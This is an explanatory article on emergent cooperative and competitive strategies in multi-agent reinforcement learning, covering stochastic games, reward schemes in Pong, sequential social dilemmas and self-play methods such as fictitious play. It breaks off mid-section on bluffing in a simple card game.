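# Emergent cooperative and competitive strategies in multi-agent reinforcement learning

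## Agents, observations, rewards and emergent strategies

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent receives information about the environment, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many repetitions, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase its total reward. Researchers apply the method to board games, video games, warehouse robots and simulated traffic. The agents often develop strategies that nobody programmed, such as building shelters, passing a ball or bluffing.

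### A two-player example

A small game from the textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) has most of the elements of a multi-agent learning problem. Two agents start in the top corners of an 11-by-11 grid, with two items near the centre. At every step, each agent moves up, down, left or right, tries to collect an item next to it, or does nothing. Each agent and item has a level. One or more agents can collect an item if they are next to it, try at the same time and have levels that add up to at least the item's level. Both agents have level 1. One item has level 1, so either agent can collect it alone, and the other has level 2, so the agents must collect it together. The level-1 item gives a reward of 1/3 to whoever collects it, and the level-2 item gives 1/3 to each agent. A round ends when both items have been collected or after 50 steps.

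At first the agents act at random, but after enough practice they settle into a 13-step routine. The agent from the left corner collects the small item and then walks to the large one, while the agent from the right corner goes straight to the large item and waits for its partner. The reward function has no term for waiting or dividing the work.

### The formal game

The general model behind such examples is the partially observable stochastic game. It consists of:

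- a set of agents, numbered 1 to n;
- a set of states, where a state s is the full description of the environment at one moment;
- a set of actions for each agent, with one action from every agent making up the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ);
- a transition rule T(s′ | s, a), the probability that joint action a turns state s into state s′;
- an observation function Oᵢ(oᵢ | a, s′) for each agent i, the probability that the agent receives observation oᵢ after joint action a has led to state s′;
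- a reward function Rᵢ(s, a, s′) for each agent i.

An episode, or one complete run, begins in a state drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Each agent receives an observation, and all agents pick their actions at the same time. The transition rule then produces the next state, each agent receives its own reward and a new observation, and the cycle repeats.

An agent's policy, πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ), gives the probability of each action after the history hᵢ of observations that the agent has received so far. In current work the policy is usually a neural network. Learning aims at a high expected return, the sum of rewards over time with later rewards discounted:

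uᵢ = rᵢ(0) + γ·rᵢ(1) + γ²·rᵢ(2) + γ³·rᵢ(3) + …

Here rᵢ(t) is agent i's reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. In the grid game γ is 0.99, so the large item is worth about 0.30 to each agent if they collect it on the 13th step and about 0.20 if they collect it on the 50th. This discounting is their only incentive to hurry. One can also read 1 − γ as the probability that the game ends early after any given step.

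Agents in this setting usually start without knowing any of these functions, including their own reward functions. An agent gets information about its reward function only from the numerical rewards it receives after it acts.

### State and observation

An observation is the part or rendering of the state that one agent receives as input. In the grid game above, every agent receives the whole state, but more often the observation differs from the state. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, contrast Go, where both players see every stone, with Texas Hold'em poker, where the state includes everyone's cards but each player sees only some of them. A robot footballer may see the whole pitch and still not know which action another robot has just chosen, so it has to infer a pass from the movement of the ball. Observations can also be noisy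 or limited to a window around the agent.

The reward function, by contrast, works on the state. An agent can gain or lose reward through events that never appeared in its input.

A corridor of five cells illustrates the consequence. The agent is in cell 3, and an item is in cell 1 or cell 5 with equal probability. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the item. It can step left or right, and it sees only the contents of the two neighbouring cells. The two possible item positions are different states that call for opposite actions, but they produce the same observation because both neighbouring cells are empty. A policy that depends only on the current observation, as in the model of *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty* (2021), must therefore give the same action probabilities in both states. With γ = 0.99, this has the following consequences.

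| What the policy uses | What the agent does | Steps to the item | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full state | Walks straight to the item | 2 | 0.99 |
| The history of observations | Steps left, and turns back if cell 1 is empty | 2 or 4 | 0.98 |
| The current observation, with a coin flip when both sides are empty | Wanders until the item comes into view | 6 on average | 0.95 |
| The current observation, with a fixed choice of "left" when both sides are empty | Finds the item in cell 1, never the one in cell 5 | 2 or never | 0.50 |

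The agent with the fixed choice shuttles between cells 1 and 2 for ever. In cell 2 it sees two empty neighbours and goes left. It turns round at the wall, returns to cell 2, sees two empty neighbours again and goes left. This behaviour results from what the agent receives as input, though someone who watched only a recording might conclude that it had learned to prefer the left side or to guard the wall.

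Memory loosens the constraint but does not remove it, because two states with the same history of observations still get the same action probabilities. Designers often supply memory through a recurrent neural network, which processes observations one at a time and keeps a running summary of them.

### Three types of game

The relation between the agents' reward functions determines whether they are opponents, partners or something in between. This is easiest to see in games with a single move. In the tables below, player 1 picks the row, player 2 picks the column, and each cell lists player 1's reward first.

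In a **zero-sum game** one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. In Matching Pennies, player 1 wins if the two coins match and player 2 wins if they differ:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In a **common-reward game** all agents receive the same reward. They have no conflict, but they can still fail, because each must choose without knowing what the other will do:

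| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |

In a **mixed-motive game** the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The standard case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, given here with the payoffs that Albrecht and colleagues use:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −5, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −5 | −3, −3 |

Whatever the other player does, defecting pays more: 0 instead of −1 against a cooperator, −3 instead of −5 against a defector. Two players who both follow that reasoning end up with −3 each, although −1 each was available. (Textbooks usually speak of "general-sum" games, a wider label that places no restriction on how the rewards relate.)

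The same classification applies to games with many steps. The two-item grid game is mixed-motive because the agents need each other to collect the large item, but only one of them can have the small one. In the routine they learn, the left agent receives a total reward of 2/3 and the right agent 1/3. If the designers had rewarded both agents for every item, the game would be a common-reward game. Researchers have changed the rewards in the video game Pong in this way to make opponents cooperate.

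### Learning while the others learn

Two families of learning algorithm recur throughout the field. Value-based methods estimate the return from each action and mostly choose the action with the highest estimate. The best-known of them, Q-learning, updates its estimate Q(s, a) after every step, moving it towards r + γ·max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy network directly. The higher the return that followed an action, the more they raise the probability of that action in the same situation.

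The simplest way to train several agents is independent learning, in which each agent runs a single-agent algorithm on its own observations, actions and rewards and treats the other agents as part of the environment. In the grid game, Albrecht and colleagues compared independent Q-learning with a single central learner that chose both agents' actions. Averaged over 50 training runs, the independent learners improved faster because each had 6 actions to explore in every state, while the central learner had 36 combinations. Both approaches eventually found the 13-step routine.

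Independent learning has a cost, which goes by the name of non-stationarity. Suppose agent 2 follows the policy π₂. From agent 1's side, the environment then appears to obey the rule

T₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) · T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂), summed over agent 2's actions a₂.

The true transition rule T stays fixed, but the formula also depends on π₂, which changes whenever agent 2 learns. Early in training, agent 1 almost always fails to collect the large item, because agent 2 is seldom beside the item and trying too. Later, the same action in the same place nearly always works, so what agent 1 learned from its early attempts is out of date.

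Many value-based methods store past steps and learn from them repeatedly, so outdated experience can keep harming what an agent learns. A chess program trained this way may keep favouring an opening that its opponent has since learned to refute, because the old victories are still in the stored data. Policy-gradient methods that learn only from fresh games have less of this problem.

Early randomness can lead agents to a poor outcome that sustains itself. In Stag Hunt, two hunters who both go for the stag get 4 each, and two who both go for hares get 2 each. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 3. Against a partner who still chooses at random, hunting the stag averages 2 and hunting hares averages 2.5, so both learners shift towards hunting hares. Once both hunt hares, neither gains by switching alone.

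Independent learners are not guaranteed to converge in general. Known convergence proofs cover restricted classes of games, some only games with two agents and two actions. Wunder, Littman and Babes (2010) analysed an idealised form of independent Q-learning in the Prisoner's Dilemma and found that it can fluctuate chaotically, with average rewards above those of mutual defection.

Parameter sharing, a common way to link agents' training, uses one network for several agents, each acting on its own observation. The network learns from every agent's experience, and agents in different positions can still behave differently because their inputs differ. On a 6-by-6 grid where two agents had to collect one item jointly, sharing shortened the training needed, although agents without it eventually reached similar returns. Sharing can fail when the task requires different roles. If two agents must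 go to different landmarks and each sees only where the landmarks lie relative to itself, a shared network has no basis for assigning them different landmarks. Adding an identification number to each agent's observation makes separate roles possible in principle, but a single network may still not learn several distinct strategies well.

The other modification is the centralised critic. Many policy-gradient methods train a second network, the critic, to estimate future return, and use that estimate to evaluate actions. A centralised critic receives more information than the agent does, for instance the observations of all agents or the full state. It is used only during training, so the trained agent still acts on its own observations. Albrecht and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a game in which a "speaker" sees which of three landmarks is the target and can send only a number from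 1 to 3, while a "listener" sees the landmarks and has to move to the right one. Training with a centralised critic reached higher returns than independent training. A centralised critic does not always help, because the extra information can also make the learning signal noisier.

### What "emergent" means

Here, a strategy is emergent if it is a regular pattern of behaviour that the designers neither programmed nor specified in the reward. In the grid game, waiting beside the large item is emergent, but collecting items is not, because agents are rewarded directly for collecting them. If the designers had added a bonus for waiting there, the agents might have behaved identically, but the waiting would not be emergent. Identifying an emergent strategy therefore requires reading the reward function as well as observing behaviour. For example, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*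 (2019) reports that as many as six strategies appeared in its hide-and-seek experiments, although the agents had no direct incentive to touch objects.

Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, proposed a stricter test with three conditions: a designer describes the system's local rules in one language, an observer describes its overall behaviour in a different language, and the observer finds the link between the two non-obvious and is surprised. Surprise, however, depends on the audience. They accepted the flocking of simulated birds as a clear case of emergence when it was first reported in 1987, but thought that it might no longer pass because wide use in computer graphics had made it familiar, even though the birds' rules had not changed. Surprise is still common in practice, and Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, gathered 26 accounts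 of AI behaviour that startled even experts. The distinction between the two languages is also useful, because designers write rewards in terms of items and steps, while observers use phrases such as "waiting for a partner".

That phrase also suggests a purpose, which the definition does not require. The right-hand agent's policy selects "do nothing" in certain states, but this behaviour alone does not show that the agent represents its partner, expects it to arrive or understands why two agents are needed. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* states that the hiders "intentionally modify their environment". They do modify it, but showing that they do so intentionally would likewise require other evidence, such as tests of what the network's internal activity encodes.

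*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses "emergent" in another sense, for behaviour that a group exhibits but no member exhibits individually. For example, a termite colony builds a mound, but it would be unreasonable to call the mound any single termite's goal. In the sense used here, a strategy can be emergent even if it belongs entirely to one agent.

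## How the reward scheme makes the same game competitive or cooperative

In the video game Pong, two players move paddles up and down at opposite edges of the screen to hit a ball back and forth. A player scores when the ball gets past the other player's paddle. In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) used Pong to study how the reward determines whether two agents compete or cooperate. They kept the game, the networks and the training procedure the same and changed only the reward for scoring.

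### One number in Pong

Each paddle had its own deep Q-network, a neural network trained by Q-learning. The two networks learned independently, and both received the same raw screen images. An agent could move up, move down, stand still or "fire", which serves the ball after a point. Conceding a point always cost 1. Scoring paid ρ, for which the researchers tried nine values from 1 to −1:

| | Left player scores | Right player scores |
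|---|---|---|
| **Left player's reward** | ρ | −1 |
| **Right player's reward** | −1 | ρ |

The player who scores receives ρ, and the other player receives −1. At ρ = 1 the game is ordinary Pong, which is zero-sum. At ρ = −1 both players lose 1 whenever the ball goes out, which makes it a common-reward game. Values in between give mixed-motive games. Lowering ρ from 1 to −1 shrinks the difference in reward between scoring and conceding, ρ + 1, from 2 to 0, so the agents have less reason to attack. It also lowers the average reward per point for two equally good players, (ρ − 1)/2, from 0 to −1, so the pair loses more reward each time the ball goes out.

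Training lasted 50 epochs of 250,000 steps each. Over the first million steps the share of random actions fell from 100% to 5%, where it stayed. Each trained pair then played ten test games to 21 points, with 1% random actions. The researchers took three measures from the game's memory:

- paddle-bounces per point, the number of times the players hit the ball before one of them scores;
- wall-bounces per paddle-bounce, which rise when players hit the ball at sharp angles;
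- serving time, the number of frames before the player who has just scored restarts the game.

| ρ | Paddle-bounces per point | Wall-bounces per paddle-bounce | Serving time (frames) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.15 ± 1.01 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0.75 | 7.58 ± 0.71 | 0.83 | 129 |
| 0.5 | 6.93 ± 0.49 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0.25 | 4.49 ± 0.43 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | 4.31 ± 0.25 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.25 | 5.21 ± 0.36 | 0.60 | 449 |
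| −0.5 | 6.20 ± 0.20 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 409.50 ± 535.24 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | 654.66 ± 542.67 | 0.01 | 393 |

At ρ = 1 the agents learned to return fast balls, and either could win regardless of who served. At ρ = −1 they learned to hit the ball straight across. In some exchanges both paddles moved to the top edge of the field and passed the ball horizontally between them, apparently without end, although the reward did not depend directly on the paddles' position or the ball's angle. Staying at the edge limits the effect of random actions, because a paddle there can stray in only one direction, and the agents moved back at the next step.

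As ρ falls, rallies first shorten, to 4.31 hits at ρ = 0, and then lengthen. At ρ = 0 an agent earns nothing for scoring, but it should still attack, because scoring ends the exchange without a penalty. The training signal is weaker, which may have produced weaker players. In the journal version of the study, *Multiagent cooperation and competition with deep reinforcement learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2017) rescaled the rewards so that the signal was equally strong for every ρ. Rally length is also ambiguous, because it rises both when agents defend better and when they attack less. It is almost the same at ρ = 0.5 and ρ = −0.5, although wall-bounces fall from 0.64 to 0.38.

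The average rally is 66 times longer at ρ = −0.75 than at ρ = −0.5. If a miss were equally likely each time the ball approached a paddle, an average of 6.20 hits would mean one miss in about seven approaches, and 654.66 hits would mean one in about 650. Such reliability is possible because the ball travels horizontally, so two paddles that already face each other hardly need to move.

An endless rally is the best outcome for every ρ below 0, but agents that are likely to miss soon may do better by attacking. Tampuu and colleagues explain that the agents then compete for the lesser penalty, ρ instead of −1. Scoring reduces an agent's penalty by 0.5 at ρ = −0.5 but by only 0.25 at ρ = −0.75, so there is less to gain from an attack at −0.75. Agents that attack also get little practice at long rallies, which could keep them from discovering that rallying is better.

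The huge spread at the two lowest values has a related cause. Exchanges that reach the stable rally go on almost indefinitely, while others end after an ordinary number of hits. In the journal version, two of the ten games at ρ = −0.75 never reached it, so the mean of 409.50 describes a typical game poorly. The spread was measured across test games between the same trained networks, so it does not show how much a second training run would differ, and the exact location of the jump is uncertain. In *How friendly is your AI?*, a Robohub article for general readers, the researchers called the changes in behaviour "smooth", which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

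### Refusing to serve

The serving times show that the agents with the longest rallies also avoided starting them. In the tests, 1% of actions were random and a quarter of those were "fire", so an agent that never chose to serve would still do so about once every 400 frames. The average serving times for ρ = 0 and below are close to or above 400 frames. These agents had learned not to restart the game, because no exchange could bring them more than 0 and most could bring a negative reward. According to Robohub, the agents in the cooperative version quickly learned never to launch the ball, and learned to rally when the researchers made them serve.

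At ρ = −1, the agents thus learned both to rally and to avoid serving, since both reduce the number of lost balls. Counting paddle-bounces captures only the rallying, and measuring serving time captures only the reluctance to serve, so both measures are needed to describe the agents' behavior. Avoiding the serve does not imply cooperation, because at ρ = 0 the agents left serving to chance but still hit the ball at sharp angles once it was in play.

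The point where competition ends also depends on the measure. Serving stops at ρ = 0, wall-bounces decline gradually below ρ = 0.25, and long rallies appear only between −0.5 and −0.75.

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, used a version of Pong in which a player gained 1 for scoring and lost 2 for conceding, the same ratio as ρ = 0.5 above. They trained some agents on their own rewards and others on the sum of both players' rewards. The sum is −1 for every point, whoever scores, so the second group in effect played with ρ = −1.

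In Pong, agents trained on their own rewards tried to score, and ended with an average of −7 each. Agents trained on the sum of both agents' rewards hit the ball gently back and forth and ended with −1 each. The tournament figures also imply that when the two kinds met, the own-reward agent got about 13 and the sum-trained agent about −25. Pong with these rewards is a Prisoner's Dilemma played over hundreds of moves, because competing scored higher against either kind of opponent, but two competitors scored lower than two cooperators.

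### Sequential social dilemmas

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, had already given a general definition of such games. In the one-move Prisoner's Dilemma, "cooperate" is an action. In Pong no single paddle movement is cooperative, and the label can apply only to a policy. Leibo and colleagues therefore sort policies into a cooperative set and a defecting set, let them play each other, and record four average returns:

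- R, for each of two cooperators;
- P, for each of two defectors;
- S, for a cooperator who meets a defector;
- T, for a defector who meets a cooperator.

Let R be each player's payoff when both cooperate and P when both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The game is a sequential social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if at least one of two further conditions holds: T > R, called greed, or P > S, called fear. The condition 2R > T + S means that steady cooperation gives a higher payoff than taking turns exploiting each other. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both greed and fear, while Stag Hunt has only fear. Chicken has only greed, because exploiting a cooperator gives the highest payoff and mutual defection gives the lowest.

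Cooperation in long games is usually a matter of degree, so researchers have to choose a measure of behaviour and thresholds that separate cooperative from uncooperative play. In Gathering, one of the two games that Leibo and colleagues built, they measured how often an agent fired a beam. Two agents collect apples worth 1 each, and each apple grows back after a set delay. Two hits from the beam remove an agent from the game for a fixed time. Hitting the other agent earns no reward, so the only benefit is having the apples to oneself while it is gone.

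The agents were independent deep Q-networks that saw a window around themselves and trained for 40 million steps. They fired more often when apples were scarcer or when a hit removed the rival for longer. When apples regrew very fast, a single agent could not collect them all, so removing the rival brought no benefit. These comparisons kept the reward function fixed and changed only the regrowth and removal delays, which determined whether aggression was worthwhile.

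Most of the Gathering settings that qualified as dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Two aggressive agents tended to take turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples. A peaceful agent with an aggressive rival never got that time, which is why its reward (S) was lower than the reward for mutual aggression (P).

The second game, Wolfpack, does change the reward. Two wolves chase a prey, and when one of them touches it, every wolf within a certain radius receives a reward. The reward is larger if both wolves are nearby. A larger group bonus or a larger radius led to more wolves per capture. Either the wolves met first and then searched for the prey together, or the first to find it waited for its partner, much like the agent beside the large item in the grid game. Depending on the settings, Wolfpack's payoffs matched the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or Stag Hunt.

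Both games can thus have the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, so a one-move model would not distinguish them. Yet larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to how hard each strategy is to learn. In Gathering, aggression is harder because an agent has to aim to hit its rival, whereas it can collect apples almost without regard to the rival. In Wolfpack, hunting together is harder than hunting alone because it requires coordination. Agents' behavior therefore depends on how difficult each strategy is to learn as well as on its reward.

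Two other settings of the learning algorithm each had the same effect on defection in both games. Agents that gave more weight to later rewards defected more. In Gathering, this is probably because removing a rival brings more reward only afterwards. Agents with more stored experience to learn from defected less, since this helped them dodge the beam in Gathering and coordinate their hunts in Wolfpack.

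Sequential social dilemmas remain a standard benchmark. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) uses them to test agents that observe only their own reward. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) describes mutual defection as a frequent result of independent learning unless someone changes the rewards or incentives.

### Larger groups

For games with more agents, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, measured how much reward agents must share before they cooperate. Each of n agents keeps a share s of its own return Rᵢ and divides the rest equally among the others. Its new return is

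Rᵢ′ = s·Rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) · (sum of the others' returns).

Each agent keeps a share s of its own reward, and the rest is split equally among the others. At s = 1 the agents are fully selfish, and at s = 1/n all n agents receive the same return. Willis and colleagues first trained agents without sharing and then lowered s in steps, with five training runs per game. In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples that grow back faster when more are left, and an emptied patch never recovers. Selfish agents stripped the patches. The group's total reward averaged 295 at s = 0.33 and 540 at s = 0.29, the highest of any setting. At s = 0.29 an agent still values its own apple about two and a half times as much as another agent's, so the agents cooperated without weighting everyone's rewards equally.

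In Clean Up, where apples grow only if someone cleans a river, the threshold was about 0.25. In one recorded run, an agent became a full-time cleaner, picking no apples and earning its reward entirely from the others' shares.

A third game, Externality Mushrooms, was not a dilemma, though it resembled one. Red mushrooms give 1 to the agent that eats them, and green mushrooms give 2, divided among all five agents. Sharing rewards did not improve the total. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so even a selfish agent gains in the long run from eating green ones, because the others will then eat green ones too. Agents that started with all five players present did not discover this and ate almost only red mushrooms. Their seemingly selfish behaviour earned them less than switching to green would have.

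Crowding can also prevent coordination, even when the reward function stays the same. In *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yamaguchi (2025) trained agents to reach a single goal on square grids 8 to 32 cells wide. Each agent lost 0.005 per step and gained 1 on arrival. Yamaguchi tested 19 combinations of grid size and density, with 50 training runs each, and measured how often all the agents reached the goal. The success rate was high only on small, sparse grids and fell towards zero as density rose. In a region of intermediate settings, coordination repeatedly appeared and collapsed during training. Yamaguchi compares these regions to phases of matter and attributes the unstable one to non-stationarity.

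Part of the decline may come simply from having more agents. An 8-by-8 grid holds 2 agents at the lowest density and 32 at the highest. If each agent independently had a 95% chance of arriving, the chance that all of them arrived would be 90% with 2 agents and 19% with 32. The boundaries between regions are also relative, because Yamaguchi set the thresholds at the 60th percentile of the measured values.

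The agents were less independent than the Pong players because they shared one network and one store of experience. Their observations included identification numbers. When Yamaguchi removed these numbers, the success rate no longer varied with density, and the coordinated region disappeared even on the small grids.

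## Self-play against copies and past versions

An agent's training opponents also shape what it learns. In self-play, the agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, so it doesn't need human players or hand-written programs as opponents. Researchers have used self-play for backgammon, chess, Go, poker and several video games.

### The training loop

Zhang and colleagues fit the main self-play methods into one general loop. For a two-player game in which both sides have the same options, a simple version runs as follows:

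1. Save the starting policy, often a network with random parameters, as version 1.
2. Choose an opponent from the saved versions according to some rule.
3. Play a batch of games between the current policy and that opponent.
4. Update the current policy with a reinforcement learning algorithm.
5. Save the result as a new version and return to step 2.

Self-play keeps opponents close to the agent's own level. Suppose a win earns a reward of 1 and a loss −1. Against a much stronger opponent, nearly every game returns −1 whatever the agent tries, so the rewards barely distinguish good actions from bad ones. A much weaker opponent causes the same problem because nearly every game returns 1. An opponent of equal strength keeps the win rate near one half, where outcomes vary most, and it improves along with the agent. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues call this a natural curriculum in *Emergent Complexity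 via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017).

However, a policy that beats its previous version is not always stronger overall. In some games strength is transitive, so a policy that beats its predecessor also beats everything the predecessor could beat. In other games, A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A, so each new version can beat the one before it without any overall improvement.

### Rock-paper-scissors by hand

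In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. If version 1 of an agent always plays rock, and each later version is the best response to the previous one, meaning the policy that scores highest against it, then version 2 always plays paper, version 3 scissors and version 4 rock again. Each new version beats the previous one in every game, and the sequence repeats forever.

Exploitability measures what this sequence fails to improve. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, define it for a pair of policies (π₁, π₂) in a two-player zero-sum game as

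expl(π) = ½ · [max J(π₁′, π₂) − min J(π₁, π₂′)],

where J is player 1's expected return, the maximum is over all policies π₁′ and the minimum over all policies π₂′. It is the average return of a worst-case opponent who plays each side half the time. If both players choose rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, it equals the largest of s − p, r − s and p − r, which are the average payoffs of answering with rock, paper and scissors. "Always rock" has an exploitability of 1, the highest possible, and so does every other version in the cycle. Equal thirds have an exploitability of 0. That makes them a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player gains by changing its own policy alone.

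Fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951, breaks the cycle by having each player best-respond at each step to the average of the other side's past play instead of its latest move. In the table below, both players start with rock and make the same choices throughout. The last column gives the total each action would have earned against all the plays so far. Both players next choose the action with the highest total, and when two actions tie, they keep the one they just played.

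| Step | Play | Rock, paper, scissors so far | Totals for rock, paper, scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, −1 |
| 2 | Paper | 1, 1, 0 | −1, 1, 0 |
| 3 | Paper | 1, 2, 0 | −2, 1, 1 |
| 4 | Paper | 1, 3, 0 | −3, 1, 2 |
| 5 | Scissors | 1, 3, 1 | −2, 0, 2 |
| 6 | Scissors | 1, 3, 2 | −1, −1, 2 |
| 7 | Scissors | 1, 3, 3 | 0, −2, 2 |
| 8 | Scissors | 1, 3, 4 | 1, −3, 2 |
| 9 | Scissors | 1, 3, 5 | 2, −4, 2 |
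| 10 | Scissors | 1, 3, 6 | 3, −5, 2 |

Step 11 is rock again, so the players still go round in the same order. But each run is three steps longer than the last (3, 6, 9, 12 and so on), while the history it adds to grows faster still. No single run can then shift the average very far:

| Steps | Rock, paper, scissors so far | Frequencies | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 1.00 |
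| 4 | 1, 3, 0 | 25%, 75%, 0% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1, 3, 6 | 10%, 30%, 60% | 0.30 |
| 19 | 10, 3, 6 | 53%, 16%, 32% | 0.21 |
| 46 | 10, 15, 21 | 22%, 33%, 46% | 0.13 |
| 14,851 | 5,050, 4,851, 4,950 | 34.0%, 32.7%, 33.3% | 0.007 |

After t steps, the average strategy has an exploitability of about 0.8/√t, so cutting it tenfold takes a hundred times as many steps. The latest choice doesn't improve, because it is always a single action with an exploitability of 1. Anyone who wants to use the result therefore has to keep the old versions and pick one at random before each game.

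Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the average strategies in fictitious play approach equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game, and Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the error after t steps always shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t. A 2025 counterexample refuted Karlin's conjecture, even without ties between best responses. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, gave a computer-checked proof that no fixed negative power of t bounds the error in all zero-sum games. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they built a game with (k + 1)² − 5 actions per player in which the error shrinks only at the rate t^(−1/k). With 20 actions, k is 4, so a tenfold improvement takes 10,000 times as many steps. Outside zero-sum games, the averages may never settle. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) recounts Lloyd Shapley's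 1964 discovery of a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which fictitious play never reaches equilibrium.

### Which past versions to play against

In a game too large for exact best responses, the rule in step 2 of the loop takes over the role of the average. Four common rules differ in how version i picks its opponent:

- **Latest only:** always version i − 1.
- **Uniform over history:** each of the i − 1 earlier versions with equal probability. Facing a randomly chosen old version amounts to facing the average of them all, so this rule imitates fictitious play, although one update is usually only a small step towards a best response.
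- **Recent window:** each version from about δ(i − 1) to i − 1 with equal probability. At δ = 1 this is the latest-only rule and at δ = 0 the uniform rule. With 1,000 saved versions, δ = 0.8 restricts the choice to roughly the last 200.
- **Prioritised:** each version with a probability proportional to a function of the agent's win rate x against it. With the function (1 − x)², a version that the agent beats half the time gets 25 times the weight of one that it beats 90% of the time.

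Bansal and colleagues used simulated sumo wrestling to compare settings of the window, the range of past versions from which opponents are drawn. They used two bodies, a four-legged "ant" with 8 powered joints and a humanoid with 17. An agent won by knocking its opponent over or pushing it out of a round arena. The winner received a reward of 1,000 and the loser received -1,000. In a draw, both agents received -1,000.

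These agents could not start learning from self-play alone, because two agents moving at random almost never produce a win they can learn from. The researchers therefore began with a reward at every step for basic skills such as standing or moving towards the centre, and phased it out over roughly the first 10–15% of training. In sumo, agents that kept the extra reward throughout training learned little more than to stand and move to the centre, and they lost clearly to agents trained mainly on winning.

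The researchers trained one agent per setting and body. At many points during training, they matched equally trained agents against one another. The table gives average win and loss rates; the remaining games were draws.

| Opponents in training | Humanoid: wins | Humanoid: losses | Ant: wins | Ant: losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest only (δ = 1) | 25% | 53% | 34% | 41% |
| Last fifth of history (δ = 0.8) | 40% | 40% | 36% | 42% |
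| Last half of history (δ = 0.5) | 63% | 17% | 36% | 41% |
| Whole history (δ = 0) | 35% | 54% | 50% | 32% |

Training against the latest version gave the lowest win rate for both the ant and the humanoid, but the best alternative was different for each. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an untrained ant is still a useful opponent in a small arena, whereas an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps, so games against it teach little. The ant's first three rows differ too little to rank those rules, especially with one training run each. In another of their games, a race to opposite goals, training against the latest opponent let one side pull ahead early, and the other never recovered.

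The humanoids developed a stable fighting stance and knocked opponents over with their heads. In one run an agent learned to charge, while its opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring. In a penalty shoot-out, the kicker learned to kick the ball high and to move quickly left and right near the ball, which Bansal and colleagues describe as fooling the defender. The defender learned to respond to the kicker's movements and to block with its arms and legs.

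Not all of this behaviour is emergent, because the researchers rewarded some of it directly to make the defender's play look more realistic. The defender earned an extra 500 for a successful defence in which it touched the ball, and another 500 if it was still standing at the end. The reward had no term for feints or sidesteps, but the claim that the kicker fools the defender is an interpretation of video recordings. Comparing the kicker's scoring rate with and without the left-right movement would show whether the defender falls for it.

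Some of the skills carried over to a task without an opponent. When the researchers exposed a sumo agent to simulated wind, it stayed upright for an average of 372 of 500 steps at the weakest force, compared with 179 for an agent trained only to walk. At the strongest force, the averages were 123 and 95.

### Bluffing as randomised play

In chess, both players see everything and move in turn, so a player can choose one best move in each position and lose nothing by being predictable. When information is hidden, being predictable can hurt a player. In one simple card game, two players each put one chip in the pot. Player 1 looks at a card, which is high or low with equal probability, and either folds and loses the chip or bets a second one. If player 1 bets, player 2, who has not seen the card, either folds and loses one chip or calls by adding a second. If player 2 calls, player 1 wins 2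 chips with a high card and loses 2 with a low one.

Player 1 should always bet with a high card. The difficult decision is how often to bet with a low one:

| Player 1 bets a low card | Average gain if player 2 always folds | Average gain if player 2 always calls |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 1/2 |
| One time in three | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Always | 1 | 0 |

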